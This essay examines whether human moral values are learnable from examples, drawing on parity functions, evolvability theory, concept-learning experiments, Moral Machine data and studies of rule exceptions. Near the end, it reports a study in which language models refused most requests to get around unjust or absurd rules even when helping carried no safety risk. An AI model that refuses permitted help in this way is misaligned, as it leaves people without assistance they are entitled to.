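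Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that values must have a description shorter than a list of cases. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) starts with an example in which our judgment of an act changes twice. We judge the act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, right when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result.

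Breaking a promise is normally wrong, becomes right if it saves a life, and becomes wrong again if it also causes many deaths. These two reversals fit a parity rule, in which each exception flips the verdict. They also fit an ordered rule, in which avoiding many deaths takes priority over saving one life, and saving a life takes priority over keeping the promise. The rules differ when breaking the promise causes many deaths and saves no one. Breaking it is then wrong under the ordered rule but right under the parity rule, because only one exception applies and the verdict flips once. Hardly anyone would accept the parity rule's verdict.

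Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from learning. People are finite and meet only a finite number of examples of right and wrong acts, but they go on to classify new ones. The three philosophers argue that the best explanation is that people have latched onto something the examples have in common. This common feature may be a very complex disjunction of properties. Suppose two games share the property F₁, one of them shares F₂ with a third game, and the third shares F₃ with a fourth. No single property unites all four, but each has F₁, F₂ or F₃.

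They also argue that a word applies to a thing because of what that thing is like. If right acts had no pattern at the natural level, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. The weakest is Jay Garfield's argument that people could learn a common pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have managed to state it. But native speakers recognize ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar, and a weighted sum of 1,000 features is easy to learn from examples even though nobody could recite the weights.

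Two other replies explain differently how people use concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify robins as birds faster than penguins, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples rather than check for a property that all birds share. John Horty describes concepts in terms of defaults, such as that birds fly unless they are penguins. If Rosch or Horty is right, people can use the concept "right" competently without having found anything that all right acts share.

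These replies weaken the argument for a shared property but make values look more learnable. Counting how many typical features something has amounts to a weighted sum with a threshold, and a default with ranked exceptions is a decision list. Averaging methods learn both easily if they have the necessary features. So the accounts of moral competence that Tsu uses against Jackson, Pettit and Smith are among the most favourable to learning by gradient descent.

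Tsu's example of jade leads to a similar conclusion. People apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu considers "jadeite or nephrite" too trivial a pattern to help those who want to reduce morality to principles. But a learner that has a feature for each mineral can quickly learn to apply the word to either, even if nothing deeper unites them.

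The last reply draws on McDowell. The acts we call cruel or pious may be united by how people respond to them, and an observer has to share a form of life with those people to see the pattern. Tsu gives the example of an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch many such performances without understanding why. On this view, a learner limited to physical descriptions might never find the pattern, while one with features for human interests and feelings might find it easily. Text written by people who share the form of life is a plausible source of such features.

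Jackson, Pettit and Smith seem right that some finite pattern exists, if only because a finite brain produces the judgments. Tsu is right that the pattern need not be a property common to all right acts, or one that anyone can state without evaluative words. Neither conclusion settles whether an averaging method could find the pattern, because a parity function is also a pattern in this sense, since someone who knows which features matter can apply it to new cases indefinitely.

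The premise that people learn from examples is more informative. Suppose a child receives 20 moral corrections a day for 15 years, about 110,000 in all. If the child learned only from averages over them, each part of the resulting values must at some stage have correlated with the verdicts at about 0.003 or more, because sampling error would hide anything weaker. A network with the same starting features and examples could then detect that correlation too. But children also hear explanations and ask questions, they can reason from a single case, and they may be born with useful features. Any of these could let them learn a pattern that doesn't show up in averages of verdicts.

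According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can have the moral skill to judge new situations reliably only if a finite number of considerations can serve as reasons, and a finite number of conditions enable or defeat them in regular ways. Critics reply that a more modest moral skill needs no such complete order and may fail in utterly novel circumstances. If the critics are right, human verdicts would follow a pattern in familiar situations but offer a learner little guidance beyond them.

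### What natural selection can reach

Another argument is that if evolution could produce human values only by following correlations, another learner may be able to recover them in the same way. Leslie Valiant, a founder of computational learning theory, provided the mathematics for this argument in *Evolvability* (2009), which treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning.

In Valiant's model, an organism carries a rule r that maps each set of conditions x to a response, +1 or −1. An ideal function f gives the best response to each x. The organism's performance is the average of r(x)·f(x), which is the correlation between its rule and the ideal one. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and a limited number of experiences determines roughly how well each performs. If some variants perform noticeably better than the current rule, selection picks one of them.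 Otherwise it picks one that performs about as well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

Valiant showed that every evolvable class is also learnable from statistical queries. Vitaly Feldman proved in *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) that the evolvable classes are exactly those learnable from correlation queries alone. Correlation queries are as powerful as any other statistical queries when the distribution of inputs is fixed, but evolution is weaker if it must work for every distribution. Decision lists and weighted sums are then learnable from statistical queries but not evolvable, because selection responds only to performance and can't separately measure how often each condition occurs.

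Parities are not evolvable even on uniform inputs. Suppose the best response depends on the parity of 20 out of 100 cues. An organism whose rule uses 19 of the right cues performs no better than one that responds at random, so selection does not favor it. If a billion organisms in each generation each tried a different set of 20 cues, they would need about 5.4 × 10^11 generations to try them all. At 20 years per generation, that is nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

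This makes it very unlikely that selection shaped any human motive to match a long parity that happened to be best for survival. But the theorem only limits whether evolution can reach a target specified in advance. It does not limit which values selection and accident can produce without such a target, so those values could still be hard to learn.

A changing environment can produce such a case. Suppose the best response depends at first on one of 100 cues, later on the parity of that cue and a second, and so on up to 20 cues. At each stage, a mutation that adds the right cue raises performance from zero to the maximum. There are 100 candidates for the first cue, 99 for the second, and so on down to 81 for the last, so 1,810 mutations are enough to reach the final parity. A learner that saw only the final behaviour would face 5.4 × 10^20 possible sets of 20 cues.

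The example is artificial, because at every stage the best response would have to reverse in half of all situations. Random drift could also produce a parity if the rule an organism followed did not affect its survival. But it is hard to see why drift would assemble 20 interlocking parts, and selection would work against them if maintaining them took any resources. Culture is perhaps a more realistic source. People who follow stern judging build up a long parity of acts, even though each judgment has only two inputs.

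The ideal function in Valiant's model also differs from human values. It describes which responses favour reproduction, whereas people value friendship, music and much else for their own sake. Even where these motives arose because they correlated with reproductive success, they may not correlate with features a reward model has. The theorem makes it plausible that the parts of human values that selection adapted to a stable target grew in small, detectable steps, but it doesn't support that conclusion for parts that came from drift, changing conditions or culture.

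### A bottleneck in motivation

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay from 2026, argues that evolution made human values learnable by compressing motivation into a few channels that each carry little information, so that a small genetic change could alter behaviour locally. On this view, people's inconsistencies are a hopeful sign, because such lossy compression would probably produce them.

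The essay supports this with a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features. It is enough to have m demonstrations, where

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ).

Here ε is the permitted error, δ is the probability of failure, and γ determines how far ahead the demonstrator looks: about ten steps for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. The essay uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

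| Planning horizon | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| about 10 steps | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| about 100 steps | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay concludes that if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, "we are doomed", but that a bottleneck would reduce that number by a factor of about 200. It expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

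The numbers do not justify such a strong conclusion, because the formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not a necessary one. A better method might need far fewer. The formula also assumes that the learner already knows the features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them, which removes the difficulty that parities pose. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

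The same formula shows how a bottleneck could make interactions easier to learn. If motivation passes through ten yes-or-no channels that a learner can observe, any function of those channels is a weighted sum of their 1,024 parities. Even the parity of all ten channels is then one feature among 1,024, so the column for 1,000 features roughly applies.

But having few channels does not help if the learner can't observe them. Suppose there is only one channel, and its signal is a parity of 20 out of 100 features of the situation. The reward then has one dimension, but the parity is just as hard to find. Valiant's model gives a reason to doubt that selection could have tuned a channel this way, but that reason concerns correlation rather than the number of channels.

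A reader of the essay also objected that a simple reward does not guarantee simple values, because a brain learns from its experience as well as from its reward. An AI system with a simple loss function can acquire complicated values from complicated training data, and a human brain could do the same with a fairly simple reward system in the brain stem. The reader also doubted that the genetic bottleneck is needed to explain whatever simplicity human values have, since any effective learning algorithm must favour simple solutions. The essay's supporters also point to single directions for "goodness" inside language models, but there is a separate dispute about how much can be inferred from them about the complexity of values.

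As a test, the essay proposes that if human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly with the number of comparisons and then level off at around 150. Such a plateau would be evidence that a few dimensions explain most of what is predictable. It would reveal little about the source of the remaining errors, because a learner levels off in the same way whether the errors come from random mistakes, disagreement between people, or a part of their values that gives the learner no signal.

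### Long descriptions, fragile values and query dimension

The essay responds to a common worry that human values are too complicated to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that human values are fragile and that no short principle generates them. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that shares nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might fill the future with repetitions of a single best experience, and people would regard that future as almost worthless.

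A class of rules can have long descriptions without having a high SQ dimension. The table compares two kinds of rule over 1,000 features, a weighted sum in which each weight takes ten bits to specify and a parity of an unknown subset. The last column gives a number of examples that would be enough for a learner with unlimited computing power to find a rule with at most 1 per cent error.

| Kind of rule | Length of description | SQ dimension | Examples |
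|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10,000 bits | at most about 2 million | about 700,000 |
| Parity | 1,000 bits | about 10^301 | about 70,000 |

The weighted sum takes ten times as long to describe and needs about ten times as many examples, but averaging methods can learn it. They cannot learn the parity, even though it has a shorter description and can be identified from fewer examples. The length of a description limits how much information a learner needs, while the SQ dimension concerns whether the learner can get that information from averages. If Yudkowsky is right that human values have a long description, developers may need a lot of data, but it does not follow that gradient descent will fail.

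Values can be fragile without being as hard to learn as parity functions. Suppose that an outcome is good only if it meets ten requirements, and that ordinary outcomes meet each of them 90 per cent of the time, independently. About 35 per cent of ordinary outcomes are then good. The share is 39 per cent among those that meet a particular requirement and zero among those that don't, so a learner can easily detect every requirement. Yet a model that misses one requirement still classifies about 96 per cent of ordinary outcomes correctly. A powerful system that pursued the outcomes this model classifies as good might never meet the missing requirement, and then every outcome it produced would be bad.

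In this example, further training would correct the model because the missing requirement correlates with its remaining errors. If the missing requirement were a long parity, more examples of the same kind would not help.

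## Studies of people: learning concepts and rules, and predicting moral judgments

The philosophers' argument from learning assumes that people learn concepts like "right" from a limited number of examples. Psychologists have tested which concepts people can learn this way. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people sort eight objects into two groups of four and gave them feedback on their guesses. The objects covered every combination of three features with two values each, such as small or large, white or black, and round or square.

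### Six ways to sort eight objects

There are only six kinds of division if the features are treated as interchangeable. The third column lists the single features that correlate with the division, and the last column gives the number of feature mentions in the shortest logical formula for it.

| Type | Objects in the first group | Correlated features | Formula length |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small | Size (1) | 1 |
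| II | Small and white, or large and black | None | 4 |
| III | Small, but the small black square and the large white square change places | Size, colour (½ each) | 6 |
| IV | At least two of small, white and round | All three (½ each) | 6 |
| V | Small, but the small black square and the large black square change places | Size (½) | 6 |
| VI | An even number of large, black and square | None | 10 |

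Type II is a parity of two features and Type VI is a parity of three. Type IV is a majority vote. In Types III, IV and V, the rule "small" is right for six of the eight objects. Shepard and colleagues found that Type I was the easiest, followed by Type II and then by Types III to V, which were about equally hard. The three-feature parity (Type VI) was the hardest, but people learned the two-feature parity faster than a simple rule with exceptions.

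Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), pointed out that formula length predicts this order exactly. He then tested 41 types of concept on 215 people. They saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in features such as size and shading, divided into examples and non-examples of a species. After 10 to 20 seconds the drawings disappeared, and participants classified every amoeba from memory. Accuracy was lower for concepts with longer formulas. Formula length and whether the smaller or the larger group was labeled "examples" together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

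A short formula does not guarantee that individual features correlate with the grouping, however. Type II has a shorter formula than Type IV, but a learner that measured only these correlations could not learn it. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, report that the advantage of Type II is fragile, since adults in newer experiments found it no easier than Types III to V unless the instructions encouraged them to look for rules or attend to particular features.

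Pape and colleagues also describe a different order of difficulty that appears in several other settings: I, IV, III, V, II, VI. This order matches the correlations in the table. Type IV has three features that correlate with the grouping, Type III has two, Type V has one, and the two parities (Types II and VI) have none. The evidence for this order is uneven. The full order appears when adults sort colours by brightness, hue and saturation, which are hard to tell apart. Four rhesus monkeys found Type II harder than Types III to V, but the researchers averaged the results for those three. Children aged 3, 5 and 8 tried only Types I to IV and found Type II the hardest.

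Pape and colleagues account for both orders with one measure, how uncertain a learner remains about an object's group after learning some of its features. For Type II, knowing one feature leaves the full uncertainty of one bit, and the only pair of features that reduces it is size and colour, which removes it all. They add up the uncertainty that remains after zero, one, two and three known features. For a person who can pick out the most useful features, the total is 2 for Type II and about 2.3 for Type IV, so Type II is easier. For a learner who can't, the total averages over all choices of features, which raises Type II to about 2.7 and makes it harder than Type IV.

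In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), a neural network given expectations drawn from language models learns some of these types more easily than others, in a pattern similar to people's.

These experiments make it less likely that people learn long parities from examples, since people struggle even with a parity of three features. But the tasks are so small that a participant can memorize the answers for all eight objects, and a computer could test all eight possible parities at once. Human values could also still contain small parities, since adults who look for rules learn Type II, a parity of two features, quite easily.

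### What a single violation teaches

Adults usually tell children what the moral rules are, but a child still has to work out how far a rule extends. For example, a rule about litter might forbid only dropping it, or also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that people settle such questions by statistical reasoning, using the "size principle". When several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is contained in another, the smaller one is more probable.

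May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) illustrates this with dice. A friend picks one of several dice with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could produce this result, but the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one. For the litter rule, if half of all violations of the wide version are failures to pick litter up, a violation is twice as likely to be a case of dropping litter under the narrow version. After five violations, all of them cases of dropping litter, the evidence favours the narrow version by 32 to 1.

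Nichols and colleagues found that a single violation was enough for participants to infer that a rule forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it, even though one violation favours this reading by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have learned to expect such rules because most of the rules they know are of this kind, though an innate bias could also explain the result. In one experiment, participants learned three rules of one kind and then saw violations of a new rule. Those who had learned rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing one. In another experiment, three such rules had a stronger effect than one. In a third, participants who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule did too.

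People can therefore learn a moral rule from very few examples when they choose between a few versions they already have in mind. This is much easier than finding 20 relevant features among 100. The two versions of the litter rule give the same verdict on everyone who drops litter, and a learner with a feature for "dropped it" versus "left it there" needs only a few labelled cases to choose between them. The experiments do not test rules whose verdict depends on many conditions.

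May adds that parents tell children not to lie but rarely spell out when lying is acceptable. May thinks children learn such details partly from experience, for example by noticing that nobody gets punished for white lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. If so, these exceptions must correlate with something a child can notice. May mainly criticizes Nichols's account for concentrating on what children are told and neglecting other ways people keep learning throughout life, such as reasoning about consistency. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a child, friend or co-worker came out, because they could not respect that person's relationship and still condemn others like it. Someone who reasons like this can change many verdicts at once without seeing labelled examples of them.

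### Fifteen million decisions about a self-driving car

The largest test of whether simple parts can predict moral verdicts uses data from the Moral Machine, a website that collected about 40 million decisions from people about whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not spare everyone. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyzed the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 types of character, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. The car would hit one group if it stayed in its lane and the other if it swerved, and in some dilemmas one group was crossing illegally.

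Their basic model gives each side a value:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

Here lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the weight of one such character. Each fₘ is 1 if a principle applies to the side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. There are two principles, a penalty for a side that the car can save only by swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. This makes 22 weights in all. The probability that a person saves the left side is

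e^(v_left) / (e^(v_left) + e^(v_right)).

For comparison, they trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on 42 inputs. These were 20 character counts for each side, the car's lane and the crossing signal. They trained each model on about 80 per cent of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. The last row of the table shows how often people agree with the most common answer to a dilemma.

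| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Both, plus selected two- and three-way interactions | 75.8% |
| Both, plus six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| Further contrasts | 76.4% |
| Contrasts combined with signal or lane | 76.4% |
| Contrasts combined with signal and lane | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
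| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model with 22 weights achieves 84 per cent of the possible improvement over chance, and the network achieves 88 per cent. If verdicts had depended on these features the way a long parity function depends on its inputs, a weighted sum of the features would have been right only about half the time.

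Agrawal and colleagues closed the remaining gap of 1.2 points by looking for dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differed most from the network's. In many of them, the car could avoid a person crossing illegally only by swerving into an animal. The simple model added up the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving, and often predicted that the animal would be saved, while most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle for dilemmas with only humans on one side and only animals on the other, and similar contrasts for old and young, male and female, fat and fit, high and low status, and larger and smaller groups.

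These six contrasts closed a third of the gap. Closing the rest took more contrasts and many combinations, and the final model has about 210 weights. So a few principles explain most of what is predictable, but matching the network takes a long list of small corrections.

The corrections are also hard to find by testing interactions between the inputs. The 42 inputs form 11,480 groups of three, but no group of three can express a contrast such as "humans against animals". That contrast applies only if one side has no animals and the other has no humans, so it depends on the counts of every type of character. Agrawal and colleagues describe the contrasts as at least as complex as twenty-way interactions. When they added two- and three-way interactions between the simple model's own features and kept the significant ones, accuracy barely rose.

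Gradient descent nevertheless found these complex features. Adding the contrasts as inputs helped the network when it had little data but made almost no difference when it had a lot, which suggests that it had already constructed them. It could construct them because "all humans against all animals" resembles a long list of conditions joined by "and", and each condition correlates with the verdict, unlike the parts of a parity.

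The website's design probably helped as well, because its creators had built dilemmas around the same six contrasts. If they had drawn two characters at random for each side, only about 1.6 per cent of dilemmas would have set humans against animals. The combinations that matter may be much rarer in everyday life than they were on the website.

### What the remaining errors could hide

The network is 3.6 points less accurate than the most common answer to each dilemma. Part of this gap exists only because the same judgments are used to find the most common answer and to score it, which inflates that answer's accuracy. Suppose people are evenly split on a dilemma and ten of them judge it. On average, the more common answer among those ten gets 62 per cent of the votes, even though nobody could predict a new person's choice better than chance.

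The rest of the gap could come from a rule that gradient descent can't find. Suppose the majority verdict follows a long parity in some dilemmas, and 80 per cent of people agree with it each time. A network that misses the parity is right in 50 per cent of these dilemmas instead of 80, so it loses 30 points of accuracy there. Such a parity could govern up to 12 per cent of all dilemmas without the total loss exceeding the gap. In the earlier example of a simple default with a parity in the hard cases, the parity needed to govern only 2 per cent.

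Agrawal and colleagues' method could not reveal such a rule. They considered the raw data too noisy, so they judged the simple model against the network's predictions. In one dilemma, a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Over 99 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill the humans, but only 11 to 26 per cent did in 44 similar dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues treated the result as noise. This is reasonable if similar dilemmas get similar verdicts, but under a parity they often would not, and the network would miss the pattern too.

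However, the same comparison is some evidence against a parity. The 44 dilemmas contained different mixtures of people and animals, but the majority verdict was the same in all of them. Swapping a girl for an executive or a cat for a dog did not reverse it. A parity over these features would have reversed the verdict in about half of the cases.

The data contain real exceptions, some of them too rare to affect overall accuracy much. For example, when the car was heading for a person and could avoid them only by hitting a dog, with no crossing signal, 79 per cent of participants saved an ordinary man but only 44 per cent saved a criminal. All the dilemmas with one criminal and one dog account for about 16,000 decisions, or 0.1 per cent of the total, so a model that got every one of them wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues found the exception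 because the new principle for humans and animals made the model's predictions worse in these cases. They confirmed it in a new experiment, where participants saved criminals 9 to 24 percentage points less often than other people.

Another exception depends on age, the crossing signal and who else is present. When the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally and could swerve into an old man instead, 64 per cent saved the boy. With an adult added to each side, only 52 per cent saved the boy's side. The extra adults should cancel out in a weighted sum, and they did when the boy was crossing legally. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children, but not adults, for breaking traffic rules. In the follow-up experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant, but the table of results shows them in the opposite direction from the website's data.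 Either the table's column labels are swapped or the effect reversed.

Pooling many people's answers can also hide exceptions. Suppose everyone follows the same default, but each person reverses it when one particular feature is present. There are 20 such features, and each triggers the reversal in a different 5 per cent of people. If a dilemma contains three of them, 15 per cent of people depart from the default. The majority follows the default in nearly every dilemma, so a model of the pooled data would look simple, although each person's verdict is a parity of two features. Researchers would need many judgments from the same person to detect this.

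The Moral Machine also cannot show how people respond to features its creators left out, such as promises, family ties, past favours and reasons for crossing the road. Its creators built every dilemma from a short list of features, so accurate predictions from that list are weaker evidence than equally accurate predictions about situations from ordinary life would be.

### When people allow a rule to be broken

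Some researchers directly study when people allow exceptions to rules. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, analyzed answers from 301 people about 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, such as needing to replace a dropped spoon or wanting to buy a second soda. Participants judged whether each person could skip the line. They also rated how this would affect the people waiting and the person cutting in, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

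A simple rule was not enough to explain the answers. People were more willing to let someone cut in if they did not want the main service, such as a cleaner at the bathroom, but approval varied gradually from case to case. As expected, the worse the effects seemed on any of the ratings, the less acceptable people tended to find the act. The correlation was strongest for the question about everyone doing the same.

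This fits the view that exceptions are built from parts that each carry a signal. Many of the 25 reasons affect the verdict through a few intermediate judgments about harm and fairness, even though the reasons look unrelated. However, the same participants gave both the ratings and the verdicts, so some may have rated an act as harmful because they disapproved of it. Awad and colleagues found no sign that the order of the questions changed the verdicts, but that does not rule this out. They also report correlations and significance tests, but not how accurately the ratings would predict verdicts on new cases.

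In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) turned such studies into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models. It has 148 short stories about three rules: no cutting in line, no damaging other people's property, and no "cannonballing" (jumping in with a big splash) into a summer camp's pool. The last rule was invented for the study, so people could not have learned its exceptions beforehand. The stories vary in whether the act defeats the rule's purpose, who benefits and who is harmed. For each story, a model has to predict whether most people would allow the rule to be broken.

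A single detail often changed people's answers sharply. Only 5 per cent would let someone skip the line to catch a flight leaving in three hours, but 88 per cent would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar order first. For the pool rule, the same act could be acceptable or not depending on why the camp had made the rule. If the camp wanted to keep the noise down, a big but quiet splash does no harm. If it wanted to protect children's artwork from water, a quiet splash is as bad as a loud one. The effects of noise and splashing depend on the rule's purpose, but each makes an act worse for one purpose and makes no difference for the other, whereas in a parity function each would make the act better half the time.

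Language models did badly on this test in 2022. InstructGPT, a predecessor of today's chatbots, was right in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "no". When Jin and colleagues had it first answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose, its accuracy rose to 66 per cent. Their preferred score, which gives more credit for recognizing both kinds of case, rose from 54 to 64, while random guessing scored 49. With only 148 stories, the sampling error in accuracy is about four points, so these differences are modest.

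The errors suggest that the model lacked some of the necessary features. It did worse than chance on questions about whether an act respected a rule's purpose. In 79 per cent of its explanations, it quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case. It even judged that cannonballing was not allowed when there was no art class to disturb. Jin and colleagues did not train the model on exceptions, so these errors don't show that exceptions are inherently hard to learn.

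Models have improved greatly since then, but recent studies measure other things. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models agree closely with the average preferences in the Moral Machine data but tend to exaggerate them, giving nearly the same answer every time where people are divided. Their judgments also depend on the language of the question. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested how details of a situation affect the choices of 22 models and found that turning on explicit reasoning made little difference.

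Models may also recognize an exception without acting on it. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 configurations of language models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They refused 75.4 per cent of the requests, even when helping posed no separate safety risk. In 57.5 per cent of cases, the models discussed the reason that undermined the rule, but they tended to refuse anyway. Pattison concludes that their refusals are disconnected from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned the exception, because its developers may have trained it to refuse such requests.

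## Experiments on language tasks and on networks trained to learn parities

Studies of moral judgment show that a single detail, such as a customer's urgent need for sugar, can reverse a verdict. They rarely measure how many details of the same story could each reverse it. In a parity, changing any one relevant feature always reverses the answer, so counting such details is one way to check how closely a task resembles a parity. Researchers have counted them for a range of language tasks, though none asks for a moral verdict.

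### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would change the label if flipped alone. A parity of all n bits has the maximum sensitivity, n, at every input. For the majority function on 101 bits, flipping a bit can change the label only when the vote is 51 to 50. About 84 per cent of inputs therefore have a sensitivity of zero, and the average over all inputs is about 8.

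If the features are balanced and independent, a low average sensitivity guarantees that a learner has some signal. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) restates the standard result that, if a label's average sensitivity is I, parities of T or more features account for at most I/T of the sum of its squared correlations with all parities. Suppose a verdict depends on 30 features and has an average sensitivity of 2. Parities of at most three features then account for at least half of the sum. There are 4,526 of these, so at least one has a correlation of about 0.01 or more with the verdict.

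High sensitivity does not imply that a function is hard to learn. The majority of 101 bits has a higher average sensitivity than a parity of five bits, but each of its bits has a correlation of 0.08 with the label, while the parity's bits have none. Average sensitivity can also fail to reveal a parity that applies to few cases. If 2 per cent of cases follow a parity of 20 features and the rest get a default label, the parity adds only 0.4 to the average, so researchers also need to look at the sensitivity of individual cases.

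Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, adapted the idea to text. Changing one word often produces nonsense, and sometimes only a change to a whole phrase alters the meaning. They therefore divide a text into separate groups of words P₁, …, Pₖ and define its block sensitivity as

max Σ Var(label when only the words in Pᵢ change),

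where the maximum is over all ways of dividing the text. The variance is over plausible replacements for the words in the group. With labels of +1 and −1, a group contributes 1 if half of its replacements flip the label, and 0 if none do.

One example is a film review that calls a movie "gorgeous, witty, seductive". Given the other two adjectives, the likely replacements for "seductive" are also positive, so that word adds nothing to the review's block sensitivity, which is 0.93. Another review praises "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior". Replacing "funny" with "bleak" makes it negative, and changing either of two other parts of the sentence can also flip the label, so its block sensitivity is 1.88.

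### Fifteen language tasks

Hahn and colleagues estimated block sensitivity for 15 tasks, with at least 150 examples per task. They used one pretrained language model, XLNet, to generate ten replacements for each group of words, and another, RoBERTa, to label the resulting texts. They considered only some of the possible groups, so their estimates are lower bounds. On 20 short reviews for which they could check every group, considering only some of them reduced the average estimate from 1.59 to 1.35 but hardly changed which reviews ranked highest.

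For simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, most texts scored below three. The highest averages came from three tasks that require some reasoning: deciding whether one text follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, and what a pronoun refers to. In one example, a passage says that Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs, who then resigned from the company, and the model has to decide whether it follows that he worked for Apple. Changing any one of five separate parts of the two texts, such as the name "Steve Jobs" in the passage or "Apple" in the conclusion, could reverse the answer.

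Simple models did worse on more sensitive tasks. Hahn and colleagues measured success as the share of errors a model avoids compared with always giving the most common label. The correlation between this measure and average sensitivity was −0.71 for a model that averages word meanings and −0.82 for an LSTM without pretraining, an older type of network that reads one word at a time. For the pretrained RoBERTa it was −0.05, but RoBERTa performed close to human level on most of these tasks, which left little variation for sensitivity to explain. Within the film reviews, RoBERTa also made more errors on more sensitive texts.

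Using RoBERTa for the labels could have distorted the estimates, because a model may change its answer when the right answer stays the same. Hahn and colleagues therefore asked people to label the altered texts for 60 film reviews and 30 inference problems. Sensitivity based on human labels correlated with the original estimates at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for inference. Human labels gave somewhat lower sensitivity for inference, but it was still clearly higher than for reviews. In a second experiment, 30 people rewrote texts to flip the label, with a bonus for each additional separate part of the text they could change to flip it. They found more such parts in the inference problems than in the reviews, and more in texts with higher estimated sensitivity.

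Hahn and colleagues conjecture that pretrained models do well on sensitive tasks because pretraining has already taught them sensitive operations that are useful for many tasks. Training on a particular task would then only have to add a simple, insensitive classifier on top. For example, matching the words of two sentences may be a sensitive operation, but once a network has a feature for "the same person appears in both", a few simple rules can use it. Giving a learner one of a parity's intermediate results has the same effect. Their experiments support the conjecture only indirectly, because they did not identify these operations inside RoBERTa.

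### Interactions between words

Sensitivity does not distinguish between many words that each contribute separately and many words that matter only in combination. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied combinations directly by making copies of a collection of simple stories that preserved interactions between words only up to a chosen order. An interaction of order three is a joint effect of three words that the effects of single words and pairs cannot reproduce.

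To make the copies, they trained networks in which the number of layers limits the order of interaction. Such a network with n layers can represent interactions up to order 2^(n−1) + 1, so two, four and six layers gave limits of 3, 9 and 33. They then used these networks to rewrite stories word by word. They also trained an ordinary transformer on the original stories and, at different stages of its training, tested it on the copies.

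| Highest order in the copy | When the transformer's loss on the copy levelled off |
|---|---|
| 3 | after about 10,000 steps |
| 9 | after about 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

Early in training the transformer did about equally well on all the copies, so it was mainly using low-order interactions. Rende and colleagues found a similar sequence with encyclopedia text and with a small model that predicts the next word.

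We would expect this order of learning if the interactions in text resembled a staircase function, in which simpler terms lead to more complex ones. But a high-order interaction does not imply a parity, since the majority of three bits also contains a three-way term. The method also cannot detect interactions that the copying networks failed to learn, and Rende and colleagues caution that the rewriting may leave some unwanted correlations in the copies.

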